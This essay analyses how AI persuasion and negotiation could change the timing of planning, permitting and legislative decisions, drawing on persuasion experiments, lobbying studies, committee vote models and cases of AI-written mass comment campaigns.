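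Once offices have good AI tools, false claims and repetition may cause little delay, because an AI could group similar letters and look up the cited decisions in seconds. Well-founded objections would take longer to deal with. If an AI notices that a developer has overlooked a protected species, the developer may have to wait for the season when surveyors can look for it, which would make the decision slower but probably better. Neighbours could also use a superhuman persuader to help convince the planning committee, which would offset some of the advantage the developer gained from using one.

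### Where persuasion comes in

Most of the time saved so far comes from writing, checking and answering faster. Persuasion and negotiation matter when the applicant and the reviewer disagree about what the rules require, whether an answer is good enough, or what the applicant should do in return for approval.

The best time to settle the first kind of disagreement is before the application. NuScale and the NRC had no clear definition of a "credible event", an accident likely enough that the design must guard against it, so they argued about individual cases during the review. A skilled negotiator might have got both sides to agree on a definition beforehand, and NuScale would then have known which analyses to include. Negotiation would have helped less with another delay, which arose because NuScale redesigned the valves of its emergency cooling system during the review and the NRC had to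 examine them again.

Early agreement doesn't always save much time overall. Suppose talks before the application cut the longest chains of questions about new methods from six exchanges to three. In Dave and colleagues' model with AIs on both sides, that part of the review would shorten by 81 days, but the whole process would shorten by only about three weeks. The complex questions about established methods would then take longest, because there are more than 2,000 of them and people have to check every answer.

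During the review, persuasion is most valuable when it prevents another round. For a major site plan in Fairfax, each extra round takes an average of 2.49 months with the applicant and 1.45 with staff, almost four months in total. A negotiator who resolved one dispute by phone instead of through a resubmission could cut the average from about 10.6 months to 6.6. If an AI already did the applicant's work instantly, avoiding the round would save only the 1.45 months with staff.

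The City of Fairfax doesn't record why plans go back to applicants. If a quarter of the extra rounds came from disagreement and the rest from errors and omissions, a negotiator who prevented all the disagreements would save about 2.2 months, or a fifth of the total time. An AI that only checked the plans could save up to three times as much by preventing the other extra rounds.

A negotiator can do more by proposing permit conditions than by arguing. Suppose a drainage engineer thinks a new car park will flood the street, and the developer's consultant disagrees. They could spend two rounds of review arguing over the consultant's calculations. An AI might instead suggest that the city approve the car park on condition that the developer builds a tank to hold rainwater. If the tank costs $40,000 and each month of delay costs $30,000, avoiding one four-month round would save $120,000, three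 times the cost of the tank. The engineer would only have to check that the tank was large enough, not accept the consultant's calculations. The developer would still have to wait out any legally required notice period, and a neighbour could still sue.

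## From changed opinions to institutional decisions

Persuading one member of a planning committee to like a car park proposal isn't enough to get it approved. An advocate has to reach the people who decide, change their minds and keep them changed until the vote. Those people must also be able to affect the outcome, and someone has to put the project on the agenda and someone has to carry out the decision. Suppose an AI changes the deciders' minds 50% of the time, and each of the other five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time. The project then goes ahead 16% of the time. If the AI always changed their minds, that would rise only to 33%.

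### Reaching the people who decide

To influence the public, an advocate needs a large audience more than a highly persuasive message. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. After their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also suggested that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage with it.

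Institutions have fewer people to persuade, but powerful people limit whom they see. A developer already knows the names of the nine members of a planning committee, and talking to each for 14 minutes, as in the debater experiments, would take about two hours in total if they all agreed to meet. In a field experiment reported in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman found that congressional offices gave a hearing more readily to people described as donors than to ordinary constituents. According to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, such access is necessary for influence but not always sufficient.

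Some institutions have started to restrict access because of AI. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, no longer accepts appeals by email. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), officials wanted fewer long AI-written appeals, in which staff risked missing the complaint. People must now appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit. If AI persuades people mainly by making more claims, a word limit removes much of its advantage. The limit also gives staff less to read, so everyone might get an answer sooner.

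### Opinions and actions

Persuading people to agree and persuading them to act seem to require different methods. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between the AI's effects on opinions and its effects on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI models and instructions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in another.

In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition but made no clear difference to how many people signed. In the second, the same instruction raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

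Although the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, most of the signatures it gained came from people who already supported it. An official who likes a project but keeps putting it off may resemble those supporters. An AI might get a faster answer from that official by listing the remaining steps and suggesting a date than by sending more evidence.

These results don't show that a person's opinions and actions are unrelated. The correlations are based on only 15 and eight groups, and the eight strategies differed by just 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. Signing a petition also carries very little risk, whereas an official who approves an unsafe bridge could lose their job.

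The effect of AI persuasion on voting intentions can vary considerably with the setting. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, people were 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if the AI had argued for that candidate rather than the rival. The effects were 8.4 to 9.8 points in Canada and 6.3 to 9.5 in Poland.

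Lin and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, not how they voted. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most voters had already made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If so, an AI would also have trouble persuading a committee member who had already taken a public position.

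### Lobbyists, staff and constituents

Legislators seem to respond differently to the same information depending on who provides it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans met legislators in person to brief them on randomly chosen bills. Legislators publicly backed 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3% of bills in the control group. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, the figure was 26.7%.

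That last figure overstates the effect, because the staff member happened to get more of the bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate an increase of 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the increase could be due to chance. However, an experiment with the same staff member a year earlier found an increase of about five points.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators and asked them to support education funding on Twitter. Adding a page of research to the request didn't help. These are weak tests, since fewer than 4% of legislators posted anything in any group.

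Legislators may discount what lobbyists tell them because they know what the lobbyists want. Ordinary people responded similarly when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told them an AI's aim and instructions, which reduced the AI's effect on all 60 issues tested. An applicant's AI is in much the same position as a lobbyist, however well it argues. An AI that works for the committee is more like a staff member, so it might persuade the committee more easily, but it has no reason to favour the applicant.

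Messages from constituents have had larger effects. Daniel Bergan found that constituents' emails raised New Hampshire legislators' support for smoke-free workplaces by an estimated 20 percentage points on critical votes (MSUToday, 2023). *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports a randomised experiment in Michigan in which constituents' phone calls raised legislators' support for a bill by 11 to 12 points. An AI might therefore influence a legislator more by persuading a few constituents to call than by writing to the legislator directly.

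More calls may not help. *Writing Your Representatives*, an article that reviews both experiments, notes that the Michigan legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and that 65 seemed to work no better than 22. The experiment was too small to settle the point, but it would make sense for legislators to care about the first few calls, from which they learn that an issue matters to voters. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion, so they may learn something from those first calls that they would not have looked up.

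Sending huge numbers of messages is even less useful where officials must judge arguments on their merits. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that American law requires federal agencies to consider what comments on a proposed rule argue, but not how many there are. Officials may also discard messages they think are fake. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) describes a study of a 2023 British government consultation on restricting disposable vapes. The health department judged 76% of the 118,756 responses fraudulent and excluded them. Nearly all of these opposed the restrictions, while about 80% of the rest supported them. The fake responses didn't change the result, but officials had to spend time identifying them.

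### Nine members and five votes

Suppose a motion needs five votes from a committee of nine, and each member independently has a 0.40 chance of voting yes. The chance of getting at least five votes is

C(9,5) × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁴ + C(9,6) × 0.4⁶ × 0.6³ + … + 0.4⁹ = 0.27

where C(9,5) is the number of ways to choose five members out of nine. Suppose also that an AI's effect of 14 points on agreement raises each member's chance of voting yes by the same amount, to 0.54. The motion then passes 60% of the time. If the committee meets monthly and everyone decides afresh at each meeting, the average number of meetings before the motion passes is 1 divided by the chance of passing.

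| Situation | Chance that each member votes yes | Chance that the motion passes | Average number of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 0.40 | 27% | 3.75 |
| AI for the motion, expert human against it | 0.44 | 36% | 2.8 |
| AI talks to members a month before each meeting | 0.45 | 38% | 2.6 |
| AI talks to members just before each meeting | 0.54 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Perfect persuader | 1 | 100% | 1 |

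The second row assumes that the AI's lead of about four points over coached debaters is the net effect when the two argue against each other. The third assumes that a little over a third of the AI's effect lasts a month. Including the usual two-week wait for the first meeting, the AI in the fourth row cuts the average total time from about 3.25 months to 1.2, and even a perfect persuader can't cut it below two weeks without a special meeting.

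The assumption that members decide afresh each month is generous, because a committee that rejects a motion in March will usually reject it again in April unless something has changed, and many committees have rules against bringing the same motion back so soon. If members never changed their votes after the first meeting, the AI would raise the motion's chance of ever passing from 27% to 60%. It would not make successful motions pass any sooner, because they would all pass at the first meeting with or without the AI.

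Assuming that members vote independently also tends to overstate the AI's effect, since members of the same party often vote together. If all nine followed the chair, the motion would have a 40% chance of passing at each meeting without the AI and a 54% chance with it. The average number of meetings would fall from 2.5 to 1.9, saving less than one month instead of two months.

The example also wrongly treats points of agreement as chances of voting yes. In the table below, two committees start with the same average agreement of 40 out of 100, and an AI raises every member's agreement by 14 points. Members vote yes if their agreement is above 50.

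| | Agreement before | Agreement after | Yes votes before | Yes votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A | 10, 15, 20, 25, 40, 45, 60, 70, 75 | 24, 29, 34, 39, 54, 59, 74, 84, 89 | 3 | 5 |
| Committee B | 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 60, 70, 70 | 34, 34, 39, 44, 44, 49, 74, 84, 84 | 3 | 3 |

The same persuasive effort may be enough to get a motion passed in one committee but not in another, because its effect on the vote depends on how many members are close to changing sides. Members may also vote against a project they like because their party or voters oppose it.

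An advocate might do better than the example suggests by focusing on undecided members. If four members firmly support a project and four firmly oppose it, the ninth decides the vote. An AI could spend weeks learning that member's concerns and negotiate changes to address them, such as a smaller building or a new bus stop. But opponents can also see who is undecided, so they will probably lobby the same person.

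### The agenda and what follows the vote

Someone has to schedule a vote before it can take place. Camp and colleagues note that their experiments took place after legislators had written the bills, and that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators choose which issues to take up and what a bill should say. An AI that persuaded a committee chair to hear a project in March instead of June would save three months without changing anyone's vote. The chair might readily agree if the project was uncontroversial and the paperwork complete.

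An advocate who can't persuade officials directly could try to change public opinion and wait for officials to follow, but this is usually slow. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) examined American states from 1936 to 2014 and found that a state's policies follow its residents' views, but that large changes build up from small ones over many years. Most of this happens because sitting officials adapt, not because voters replace them. In the Niskanen Center's *Can State Politicians Be Held Accountable to the Public*, Warshaw attributes this adaptation partly to officials' fear of losing the next election.

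Most of the effect of one conversation with an AI disappears within months, so the effect of a single campaign would probably fade before policy changed. An AI would have to keep persuading people for years or give them reasons they remembered. However, Caughey and Warshaw measured the general direction of state policy, and a single decision can come much faster, particularly just before an election.

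Winning a vote may not secure the intended result. In 2019, Berkeley, California, banned natural gas in new low-rise buildings. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a restaurant association sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2023. Getting the city council to vote six months earlier would not have saved the ban. An AI could have helped more by predicting the legal objection and suggesting a rule more likely to survive it.

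### Rivals with the same AI

A dispute over gas appliances near Los Angeles shows how several campaigns can compete for the same few votes. In June 2025 the region's air-quality board considered charging manufacturers a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Staff had worked on the proposal for nearly two years. Opponents used CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform, to send the board more than 20,000 emails. The board usually gets fewer than six comments on an item. It rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

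People inside the agency told reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but it is hard to know how much. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, and three of the five supposed senders who answered the agency's questions knew nothing about the messages. The board also faced other pressure. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that a coalition including the local gas company persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the plan, and that a federal prosecutor threatened to sue. Environmental groups argued for the plan. The board rejected it and voted to consider weaker options, which its chair did not expect to come back before the following year.

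Opponents of a project often gain from any postponement, because the project stays unbuilt in the meantime. They only need to raise enough doubt for a committee to ask for another report. An AI that found one plausible new objection before each monthly meeting could delay the project for as long as the committee was willing to investigate.

Competing persuaders can slow a decision even if neither side wants delay. Suppose a committee member checks one argument a day and decides when one side is five sound arguments ahead.

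| Who supplies the sound arguments | Average time to decide |
|---|---|
| Only the developer | 5 days |
| The developer supplies three in four, opponents one in four | 10 days |
| Each side supplies half | 25 days |

If neighbours who could not afford a planning consultant get an AI as good as the developer's, the decision might move from the second row to the third and take 15 days longer. If only the developer gets a better AI, a decision that used to be evenly contested might move the other way and take less time. In their study of AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most capable AI could let a campaign beat rivals with a stronger case. A decision made quickly for that reason could easily be wrong.

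How often organised opponents appear may therefore matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Many permits and purchases face no organised opposition, only the official's own doubts. In these cases the few people who decide are easy to identify, and an AI that answers their questions well could save a meeting or two. On a controversial project, members have advisers who check what they hear, voters who may punish them and lobbyists on both sides. If both sides used equally good AIs, these would tend to cancel out each other's effect on the vote while adding to what members have to read.

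Committees can limit the delay through their procedures. If the chair let each side submit only five arguments by a fixed date, a member who checked one a day would finish in ten days, however many more the two AIs could write. Each side would then have a reason to choose its strongest arguments. The committee might occasionally miss a decisive sixth argument, so it would need a way to admit important new facts, which both sides would probably claim to have.
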